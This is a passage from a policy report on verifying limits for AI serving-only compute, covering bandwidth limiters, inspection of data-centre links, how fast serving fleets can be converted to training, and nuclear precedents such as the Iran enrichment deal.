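| Proposed limit | 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB/s) | 1 to 10 Mb/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s) | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin based their token rate on published measurements of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They estimate 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip group, slightly above the range they recommend, so by their figures a busy modern pod might need an exception.

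The highest limit, Lucid's, is about a thousand times the lowest, Scher and Thiergart's. Lucid's pod reads about 11 times as many tokens per second. Lucid also allows nearly twice as many bytes per token, because it counts ordinary text instead of compact token numbers, and then triples the total for encryption and formatting. Images multiply the requirement by another 11. Lucid also leaves slightly more headroom, setting the limit at about twice the expected peak instead of one and a half times.

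The higher token rate mostly reflects newer hardware and a different model. The allowance for images is more of a choice. If most pods served only text, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, Lucid's assumptions would support a limit of about 90 Mb/s for those pods. Lucid's penalty is inversely proportional to the limit, so the minimum penalty would rise from 350 to nearly 4,000.

The limits also have different targets. Scher and Thiergart wanted to slow the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which fits in one of their pods. Lucid would allow nearly ten times the bandwidth Scher and Thiergart estimated for low-communication training, so its limit would not slow such a run. Lucid's limit works only if the forbidden model is too large for a pod, so a regulator who wanted to stop the training of smaller models would need smaller pods or a much lower limit.

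### What a verifier has to establish

These limits work only if the verifier knows which equipment belongs to each pod. The operator would declare the pod's chips, memory and storage, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the equipment. Lucid Computing wants to cap storage because the penalty in its design depends on how much of a model one pod can hold. It also wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. The router accounts for a factor of about 16 in the 370-fold penalty, and the bandwidth limit accounts for the remaining factor of about 24.

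The verifier must also establish that no other links connect the pods. The monitor in the July experiment covered only the main Ethernet connection and the links inside each server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a complete version would have to cover every network card and the separate networks that operators use to manage their machines. Software can't count traffic on undeclared links, so finding them takes physical inspection. Lucid would have inspectors open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones, and then rely on cameras, special enclosures and random visits.

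*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for agreements between rival states, calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters the data centre, and the devices they handle. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers, but would send the verifier only an alarm.

The verifier also has to know that the limiter is intact. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol, the operator has to attest, with either a simple promise or a cryptographic proof from security hardware, that the monitor covers all links and that nobody has altered its readings. Rival governments might accept neither. The draft design assumes that each side will distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. Lucid suggests putting two limiters in series, one made by each side. Data has to pass through both,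 so the stricter one determines the speed. Neither side has to trust the other's device to enforce the limit, provided that inspectors can confirm the wiring.

Loading a model is the hardest part of ordinary serving to fit under a low bandwidth limit. At 1 MB/s, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 39 hours to load at 16 bits per weight. Lucid's 6-trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per weight, would take about a year and a half at 1 Mb/s but only 13 hours at 1 Gb/s. The lower limits therefore need an exception for loading, but Lucid's 1 Gb/s limit might not.

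Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest permitting rare bursts or judging traffic by its total over a longer period. They also note that loading weights sends data in only one direction, unlike training, which gives the verifier another way to tell the two apart. The verifier would still need to know which weights had arrived, because the same route could carry updated weights to pods generating rollouts for training.

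All these checks apply only to declared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, of which five included restrictions on bandwidth or latency and seven included on-site inspectors. They argue that governments could keep control of chips in monitored facilities, if necessary by cutting the power, but that hidden chips become much harder to find when a violation requires fewer of them.

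Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, they write, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill 78 pods of 128 chips and nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Other evidence can help. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but it looked only for large sites and identified the facilities housing just 15 per cent of the total.

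### Reading and recomputing the traffic

To check which model a pod is running or what its users are doing with it, a verifier needs evidence about the content of the traffic, which a bandwidth limit doesn't provide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that commit the operator to the data without revealing it, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any of them. Under the draft design for rival states, a secure, isolated system inside the facility would then rerun a random sample of the work to check that the declared model had produced it. This could support much more detailed rules than a bandwidth limit, including lists of permitted models and forbidden uses, but it is also much harder to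 build. Amodo Design hashed a 400 Gb/s link with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but needed a powerful server for that one link. Some schemes also require operators to prove that they have wiped a machine's memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system without its disks, and could take over 24 hours for a system with 15 TB of disk storage. Lucid Computing points out that chips do not always give identical results when they repeat a calculation, that the reruns need extra hardware, and that both sides have to trust a system handling secret weights and private conversations. It therefore proposes traffic limits as a first phase while engineers work on recomputation.

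## How fast a serving fleet can be turned over to training

An operator that had accepted limits on its chips could later abandon those limits, remove any limiters and use its serving fleet for a training run. How much warning other governments would get depends partly on how long the switch takes. Several companies already move chips between serving and training every day, though mostly for jobs far smaller than a frontier run.

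### Companies that already share chips

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a 2025 description of its serving system, says the company uses all its servers for requests at peak hours in the day and moves some to research and training at night, when it has fewer users. Over 24 hours in February 2025, serving V3 and the reasoning model R1 took 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s. The peak comes to 2,224 chips, more than the 2,048 that trained V3. The servers also had fast links between them, which each decode group needed because it spread its experts over 144 chips in 18 servers.

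On average that day, about 410 of the chips used at peak were free. If they had done nothing but train and had lost no time to interruptions, they could have supplied all of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in about nine months. DeepSeek did not disclose which jobs it ran at night.

ByteDance had studied such loans earlier. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler of the same name that lends idle inference servers to training jobs. Aryl gets the number of spare servers from the program that manages serving, then adds them to the list of machines that training jobs may use, without moving any equipment. When traffic rises again, Aryl first shrinks the training jobs that can continue on fewer chips. If that does not free enough servers, it selects others to return, interrupting as few jobs as possible.

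They simulated the scheduler using 15 days of records from 3,544 training chips and 4,160 inference chips. The average wait before a training job started fell from 3,072 seconds to 2,008, and the average time to complete a job fell from 4.6 hours to 3.1. In a trial on 64 real chips, each interruption delayed a training job by 63 seconds on average. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, reports nearly the same gains. It also reports that the share of inference chips in use ranged from 42 per cent in the quietest hours to 95 per cent in the busiest, which is why so many could be lent.

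The inference chips, Nvidia T4s, did useful training work even though they were weaker than the V100s that ByteDance used for training and had half the memory. But the cluster ran more than 50,000 jobs in 15 days, and even the large ones lasted only about 14 hours on average. Li and colleagues also lent servers only within a single data centre, to keep the bandwidth between them high. The experiment is good evidence that a well-connected fleet can switch quickly, but only weak evidence about a run that needs thousands of chips for weeks.

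Switching takes longer when a company keeps its serving and research clusters separate. Runway, which makes video-generation models, takes 20 to 60 minutes to move a server between them, because the cloud provider has to empty the server, shut it down and set it up again in the other cluster (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026, *Borrowing the Night*). Runway accepts the delay so that a faulty research job cannot disrupt its customers. With a single shared cluster, Dorsey and Kafonek note, the transfer would only be a scheduling decision. Research jobs on servers borrowed from the serving cluster have to tolerate interruption, because Runway returns the servers to serving before the morning peak.

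Two systems from 2026 temporarily use serving chips for rollouts. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the serving model and the model in training on the same chips, so the chips can alternate between them without reloading either. In a replay of a day of real traffic on eight H800s, serving used only 18.9 per cent of the chips' computing capacity. Fewer than 5 per cent of the weights change at each update, and sending only the changes took less than 20 seconds over a 20 Gb/s link.

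*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, which comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. The system moves an idle model's weights into the server's ordinary memory, which frees the chips in about one second, and restores the model in about four. Starting the same model from scratch takes more than four minutes. Using a week of records from 1,100 H20s, Shi and colleagues estimate that Ant could lend up to 38 per cent of the chips' time. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that borrowers always have work and that the free chips are conveniently located.

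Chips also move in the other direction, from research to serving. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet demand for its image generator in March 2025. The quotation doesn't include how long the transfer took, but it shows that a leading laboratory used some of its hardware for both research and serving.

### From the last request to the first training step

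An operator converting a whole fleet would first stop taking new requests. It could then wait for answers in progress to finish or, if it no longer cared about its users, cut them off. At DeepSeek's speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes about eight minutes.

The operator must next install the training software and load the model. Runway's 20 to 60 minutes is a reasonable allowance for rebuilding a server, and an operator can rebuild many at once. Loading the model can also be quick. V3's full training state is 10.7 TB, and DeepSeek reports that its file system could read more than 7 TB per second across 180 servers. The training text is larger, about 59 TB for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, but the V3 run used only about 1.1 TB of it a day, so most of it can arrive after training starts.

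Collecting and cleaning that text takes much longer, as does settling the model's design. An operator could do both in advance, using ordinary computers and a small number of accelerators.

Testing the network is probably the slowest step on a fleet that already has fast links. A failed cable in a serving fleet affects one copy of the model, but in ordinary training the whole cluster runs only as fast as its slowest part, so engineers have to find bad cables and weak chips before the run starts. As a rough estimate, this testing takes a few hours for an operator that regularly trains on the same machines, and several days for one whose network has carried only serving traffic.

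The operator can then start the run. At V3's pace of 20 seconds per step, it would complete 180 steps in the first hour, enough to reveal many faults. Fixing them could take several more days, especially if the operator had never run the software at that scale.

### Estimates for three kinds of fleet

The conversion times below are estimates. They assume that the operator has prepared its software and data in advance.

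| Starting point | What has to change | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet with a full training network | Software | Less than a day with practice, about a week without |
| Pods with limiters on existing fast links | Limiters and software | One day to two weeks |
| Pods without fast links, using low-communication training | One fast link per pod | A few days to three weeks |
| Pods without fast links, using ordinary training | Thousands of cables and many switches | Three to eight months |
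| Chips with reduced arithmetic speed | Software | Same as the first row, but a slower run |
| Chips with locked links | The lock or the chips themselves | Unknown for breaking the lock, at least four months for new chips |

*A fleet with a full training network.* Published switching times range from seconds to an hour, so most of this estimate allows for tests and faults. Conversion takes far less time than the training that follows. Repeating V3's pretraining on the same number of chips would take 54 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as large, would take roughly a month on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed.

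How quickly pods without fast links to each other can be turned over to training depends largely on how the limit works. If a limiter sits on an ordinary network, as in the 2026 prototypes, engineers can remove or bypass it and then test the links. If the pods never had fast links, the operator has to buy and install them.

Ordinary training on 16 pods of 128 chips would need 50 GB/s of bandwidth out of the pod for each chip, as in a normal training network. That takes 2,048 cables at 400 Gb/s, with an optical module at each end, and 32 switches with 64 ports each. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need at least 100,000 such cables to connect the pods to switches, and more to connect the switches to one another.

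Experience with large clusters suggests that installation need not take long. In 2024 xAI built a data centre with 100,000 H100s in 122 days and began training 19 days after the first rack arrived, though the project was exceptionally fast and had a willing supplier. The estimate of three to eight months assumes two to six months for the delivery of switches, optical modules and cables, and three to eight weeks for installation and tests. The delivery time is the least certain part of the estimate, because it depends on stocks and on whether suppliers will sell. An operator that had stockpiled the parts could avoid this wait.

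Low-communication training needs far less equipment. With 16 cables and one switch, the operator could give each of the 16 pods a single 400 Gb/s link. Exchanging V3's updates by the ring method would then take about 50 seconds. With one exchange every 2,000 seconds, as in the earlier DiLoCo example, the exchanges would lengthen the run by 2.5 per cent.

By the rough estimates given earlier, training across 16 pods over the slow links takes 1.9 times as much computation, so the V3 run would take about 105 days instead of 54. Waiting for the full network would save time only if it arrived within about seven weeks. With 100,000 chips, training would take 4.8 times as much computation, and a month-long run would take nearly five months. An operator of that size would have good reason to order the full network, although it could begin training over the slow links in the meantime.

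Capping a chip's arithmetic speed in manufacture does not delay its conversion from serving to training. Ant's H20s could start training as soon as any other chips, but an operator would need about 13,700 H20s to match the combined arithmetic speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3.

If the links are locked, new cables would not help, and the operator would have to defeat the lock or replace the chips. Nobody can estimate in advance how long defeating the lock would take. It might prove impossible, or a team might find a method in secret and then apply it to every chip of the same design within days. Replacing the chips would take at least as long as xAI's project if the operator could buy unrestricted chips freely, and perhaps years if it had to make them. Replacement is the only option for chips with one model's weights built into their circuits, such as Taalas's.

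### What outsiders could notice

Preparation is hard to detect from outside because writing software, cleaning text and running small experiments look like normal work at an AI company. Insiders would know, however, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to expose violations effectively. If a fleet already has a training network, preparation is the only stage that might give outsiders months of warning.

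If someone monitored the suppliers, equipment orders would give months of warning that an operator planned to build a full network between pods. An order for 100,000 optical cables is hard to explain for a buyer that claims only to serve text. But an order for sixteen cables and a switch would attract no attention, and an operator could say a larger order was for a new data centre and then use the parts elsewhere.

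Satellites would probably miss rewiring because it happens inside existing buildings, but inspectors or cameras at the edge of each pod could detect it on the first day. Chip tracking would not help detect most conversions, since the operator uses chips it has already declared. It would help if the operator had to replace locked chips, because a large delivery of unrestricted ones would give warning well before the training run.

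Lost serving capacity is the most public sign, but only if the operator takes chips that users need. DeepSeek's average load was 18 per cent below its peak, and the inference cluster in ByteDance's records was about 35 per cent idle on average. At Ant, rarely used services held about 4,000 H20s, and roughly 3,000 of those chips received no valid requests in either of the two weeks that Shi and colleagues examined. Ant kept them ready for tests and for returning to older versions. The idle share would be much lower across a whole company, because the study selected services with little traffic, but users would not miss such chips.

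Diverting more than the fleet's idle share to training would slow answers or force the operator to turn users away. Customers would notice within minutes but could not tell why. Companies already ration their services when demand jumps, and an operator could blame a fault or move everyone to a smaller model. The cause of an outage might therefore stay unclear for days unless inspectors could enter the site.

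Electricity use might also reveal a switch to training, because a serving fleet's load falls at night while a long training run keeps it high. But a company that fills its quiet hours with rollouts or other batch work already has a flatter load, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a state's workloads from power consumption.

For a fleet with a full training network, most of the warning time would therefore come during the training run, after conversion. The closest equivalent of breakout time, the nuclear measure of how long a state needs to make material for one bomb, is conversion time plus the length of the run. Other governments would have about a month to respond to the run of 10²⁶ operations described above if inspectors noticed on the first day, and possibly less if they noticed only when customers complained.

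### The cost of withdrawing chips from users

An operator loses no sales by training on idle chips, but diverting chips that are serving users can lose it much more in sales than the hardware costs. DeepSeek calculated that a day of its serving would have cost $87,072 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and would have earned $562,027, or about $12.90 per GPU-hour, if every user had paid R1's full price. At this rate, diverting the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3 would sacrifice $36 million in sales, compared with a rental cost of $5.6 million. The true loss would be much smaller, since DeepSeek offered its website and app for free and gave discounts at night.

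Anthropic's figures also suggest that serving earns far more than it costs in computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Revenue for the same period was $16.3 billion, according to The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* Each dollar spent on serving capacity therefore supported at least about $5.50 of revenue. Because most of the spending already went to research and development, turning over the entire serving fleet would have increased that budget by less than two-thirds. Anthropic would have given up its main source of income for a modest gain in training capacity. If an agreement had already closed or converted the research clusters, the serving fleet would be a much larger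 share of the remaining capacity.

Estimates of the monthly revenue from a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents range from roughly $90 million to about $930 million. The low estimate assumes that 100,000 chips use about 100 megawatts. It relies on a statement by OpenAI's finance chief, relayed by Ben's Bites, that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and more than $20 billion in annualised revenue. This estimate is too low for serving chips because OpenAI's capacity includes research hardware. The high estimate uses DeepSeek's theoretical rate, which overstates revenue because it assumes every user pays full price.

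A company that stopped serving its customers for a month would also risk losing them for good. That is a strong commercial deterrent, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could cover the company's losses.

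## Reactor design and enrichment limits as nuclear precedents

The concept of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, where governments have tried since the 1950s to let countries generate electricity from uranium without letting them build bombs. They have promoted reactors that are hard to misuse and, in the 2015 deal with Iran, capped the equipment that enriches uranium. Both methods resemble inference-only computing.

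Specialists distinguish two kinds of barrier to misuse. Intrinsic barriers are part of a facility's design or materials, such as spent fuel too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. Extrinsic barriers depend on what governments do, such as sending inspectors or controlling the fuel supply. By these definitions, a chip that could not train would be an intrinsic barrier, and a camera at the edge of a pod is an extrinsic one.

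### Why light-water reactors seemed safer

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Bomb-makers usually want about 90 per cent uranium-235. Plutonium forms in any reactor whose fuel contains uranium-238, but a country has to extract it chemically from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing.

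Britain and France's first power reactors ran on natural uranium and were based on the reactors that made plutonium for their bombs. The United States instead promoted the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water and needs uranium enriched to about 4 per cent. According to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004), American officials thought this design's greatest security advantage was that customers who misused a reactor risked losing their fuel. The United States then had an effective monopoly on that fuel, so the main barrier to misuse was its control of the supply rather than anything in the reactor itself.

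The light-water design also had intrinsic advantages. It makes less plutonium than a natural-uranium reactor of the same size. Its fuel stays in longer and becomes more radioactive, so reprocessing needs more shielding. Most natural-uranium reactors refuel while running, but a light-water reactor has to be shut down, which makes its fuel easier to track. Through the 1970s, many people, including senior officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, believed that plutonium from light-water reactors could not be used in bombs.

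Gilinsky and colleagues argued that these advantages had become much smaller. A standard 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor makes about 250 kg of plutonium a year, and a warhead needs about 5 kg. An owner who removed some of the fuel after one operating cycle instead of the usual three would get plutonium close to weapons grade. A small, crude reprocessing plant could extract it, and inspectors might not find the plant before it started operating.

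The fresh fuel offered a second route. A bomb-maker could crush the pellets, turn the powder into gas and enrich it further in a hidden plant. Gilinsky and colleagues calculated that this plant could be a fifth the size of one starting from natural uranium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor takes in roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, enough for about 26 bombs.

They still considered the light-water reactor generally preferable to other power reactors, so the dispute is about how much protection it gives. No country appears to have built its weapons with plutonium from a light-water power reactor. But the American fuel monopoly did not last. Demand for light-water reactor fuel encouraged other countries to develop enrichment technology more dangerous than the reactor itself, including the gas centrifuge, which is cheaper to run and easier to hide than the older method.

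### The reactors promised to North Korea

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its natural-uranium reactors and its reprocessing plant. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors and supply fuel oil until they were running. Until 2001, the State Department defended the exchange by saying that light-water reactors were "proliferation resistant", meaning that North Korea would struggle to reprocess their fuel.

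Gilinsky and colleagues disagreed, because North Korea had already reprocessed fuel from its own reactor. The promised reactors were also nearly ten times the size of those they would replace and could have made about twice as much plutonium, though it would have been harder to extract.

Nobody finished the new reactors, so the case can't settle that argument. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its old reactor, reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had kept under seal, and tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze had left the old equipment and fuel in the country, much as a bandwidth limit would leave an operator with its chips.

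### Rebuilding Iran's Arak reactor

When the 2015 deal took effect, Iran had nearly completed a 40-megawatt reactor at Arak, designed to use natural uranium and heavy water. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* notes that the reactor's spent fuel would have contained enough plutonium for weapons. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, so 250 days at full power would have produced about 9 kg.

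Iran agreed to rebuild its Arak reactor to a different design, set out in *Annex I*, the nuclear section of the deal published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The new reactor would produce at most 20 megawatts and use about 350 kg of uranium oxide enriched to 3.67 per cent. A core this small contains little uranium-238 to turn into plutonium. After a cycle of about 250 days, it would hold about 850 grams of plutonium-239, the isotope best suited to bombs, at a purity of 78 per cent. Weapons-grade plutonium is usually at least 93 per cent pure. Counting all isotopes, the reactor would make about 1.6 kg of plutonium a year, so making 5 kg would take more than three years.

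The deal added extrinsic barriers to the new design. Iran agreed to send all the reactor's spent fuel abroad and do no reprocessing for 15 years. It also agreed to remove the old reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete. Iran did so, but destroying a component is a weaker barrier if the owner can replace it. In 2019 the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought a spare set of the vessel's tubes.

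Israel bombed Arak in June 2025, before the rebuilt reactor had started up. Neither Arak nor the North Korean project therefore tested how well a proliferation-resistant reactor limits an owner who wants a bomb.

### How much work enrichment takes

The Arak redesign made plutonium harder to obtain, but it required enriched fuel. Enrichment was the other route to a bomb, and the deal limited it directly. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards. Each machine separates the isotopes only a little, so operators connect many machines in cascades. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

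SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so *F* = *P* + *W* and *Ff* = *Pp* + *Ww*.

Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 218 kg of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The formula gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU of enrichment work. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27.8 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium and takes about 5,360 SWU to produce.

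| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 0% |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 73% |
| Enriched to 20% | 130 kg | 430 SWU | 92% |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 110 SWU | 98% |

The last three rows assume that the waste from further enrichment is as rich as natural uranium, so the operator can reuse it.

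Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent consists of removing uranium-238, and low-enriched fuel has already had most of it removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent enrichment there are 26, and at 20 per cent only 4.

Gilinsky and colleagues say that fuel enriched to 4 per cent is "about 80 percent of the way" to bomb material, slightly further than these figures imply. The difference depends on how much fuel the bomb-maker is willing to waste. If the bomb-maker used 1.2 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium per bomb instead of 750 kg, and discarded waste that still contained 2 per cent uranium-235, less than a fifth of the original work would remain.

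### The 2015 limits

For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium) at that level. The annex does not mention breakout time, but the Obama administration said the aim was to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year.

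The formula shows how the limits worked together. An IR-1 centrifuge performs roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them perform about 4,550. The permitted stockpile already contains about 940 SWU, so a first bomb would require about 4,420 more. The table changes one limit at a time and leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

| Change to the limits | Time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb |
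|---|---|
| None | Nearly 12 months |
| Unlimited stockpile at 3.67% | About 4 months |
| About 19,000 IR-1s | About 3 months |
| Stockpile of 300 kg at 20% | About 5 weeks |

No single limit would have been enough. Even all the limits together left little margin, because Iran kept another 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, an underground site where the deal banned uranium enrichment. Using those too would have cut the time to less than ten months.

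The deal also restricted research on better centrifuges. Iran could test only small numbers of the newer types. One of these, the IR-6, does the work of five or more IR-1s. Without these restrictions, Iran could have kept to the limit on the number of machines while greatly increasing their output.

The IAEA could monitor all this with electronic seals, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and daily visits to the main plant at Natanz. It would track uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and critical centrifuge parts for 20. If it suspected activity at an undeclared site, a dispute over access could last up to 24 days.

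According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the IAEA verified that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of the total. The deal let Iran store the surplus machines at Natanz under monitoring, so Iran would still own them if the agreement failed.

### From the American withdrawal to December 2026

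In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and then the enrichment ceiling. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, restricted inspections in February and reached 60 per cent in April. In February 2023 a Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days.

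EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of its most highly enriched uranium by 13 June 2025. If enriched further, this 60 per cent material would be enough for about ten bombs. The further enrichment for each bomb would take only about 110 separative work units (SWU), which roughly 175 IR-6 centrifuges could perform in seven weeks. A plant that small would be much easier to hide than Natanz.

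Israel attacked that day, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan (IFEP), the day before the attack, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. As of November 2026, the agency still "does not know IFEP's exact location", according to its confidential report, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

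A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again hit nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It ended in June with a memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two sides were to negotiate the rest within two months, as Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) reported.

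They did not reach an agreement. In November Qatar and Pakistan reportedly proposed restoring the 3.67 per cent ceiling, but the only source is an Al Arabiya report relayed in Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). Iran's security chief again refused to send the enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

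Nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Bushehr, the one part of Iran's programme still under regular inspection, is a light-water reactor that runs on Russian fuel, the kind of plant that the United States promoted as safer.

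The limits worked while both sides kept to them, and they ended because the United States withdrew, not because of a technical trick. Other governments then had almost six years of warning, from the first breach to the bombing, but did not negotiate a replacement. Gilinsky and colleagues had written in 2004 that the whole system of control would fall apart if bomb-makers expected no reaction to violations. Limits on a serving fleet would also depend on violators expecting a reaction, but a month-long training run would leave far less time to react.

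### Comparing enrichment with computing

Centrifuges, like AI accelerators, have both permitted and dangerous uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, explains that the technologies that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. A large centrifuge plant is in effect many small ones running side by side, and its owner can rearrange them fairly easily to enrich uranium further. Gilinsky and colleagues also warn that a legal plant would hide many of the signs of a secret one. A large AI serving industry could similarly provide an innocent explanation for buying chips and hiring people who know how to run them.

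Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an international body like the IAEA to oversee AI. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a similar system might suit AI, but only if the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, requires substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that someone could monitor and control. Accelerators are such assets, but model weights and training methods are not physical, and Vermeer considers non-physical assets far harder to govern.

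Model weights resemble low-enriched uranium because whoever holds them starts with most of the work done. Pretraining took more than 95 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, and a finished base model lets a developer skip that stage. The Iran deal limited the uranium stockpile, but an operator needs a model's weights to serve it, and weights, unlike uranium, can be copied at almost no cost. The comparison holds only for improving an existing model, since a new and larger one needs its own pretraining.

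The clearest difference is that physics fixes the separative work needed for a bomb, while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls as methods improve. Producing enough 90 per cent enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium will always take about 5,360 SWU if the waste has the same uranium-235 content, so negotiators could calculate the effect of a limit years ahead. If the computation needed for training halved every year, a cap that gave twelve months' warning at first would give only three after two years.

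Better centrifuges can also shorten breakout time, but the Iran deal could limit their development by restricting tests of physical machines. Research on training methods uses equipment that is much less visible. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms and in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. A cap on computing would therefore need regular revision, whereas Iran's enrichment ceiling could stay the same for fifteen years.

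Uranium is also easier to measure than computation. Inspectors can weigh it, check its enrichment and swab surfaces for particles that remain long after the work has stopped. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a training run once its memory has been wiped. Scher and Thiergart's nearest equivalent to these checks is "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. The verifier checks the register, perhaps by rerunning some of the work, and the operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Unlike missing uranium, which inspectors might later find and weigh, an unexplained chip-hour cannot be recovered.

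Both kinds of inspection start from what the owner declares. Iraq hid an enrichment programme from the IAEA until after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency also missed enrichment programmes in Libya and North Korea. The Iran deal tried to reduce this risk by tracking uranium from the ore onwards. Scher and Thiergart would likewise track chips from the factory, since few companies make them. That would work better for future chips than for the millions already sold, because nobody has a complete record of where those are.

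One clause of the Iran deal comes close to a "may serve, may not train" rule. Russian-made fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors did not count towards the 300 kg limit. Fuel made in Iran could also be exempt, but only if a technical group agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas for centrifuges. The annex suggests adding impurities to make that harder, and the IAEA would monitor production to check that Iran followed the approved process. An agreement on AI could similarly exempt chips from a cap only if experts agreed that their owners could not readily use them for training. A chip with one model's weights built into its circuits might qualify, but an H20 would not.

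## Treaty proposals that cap clusters, and their critics

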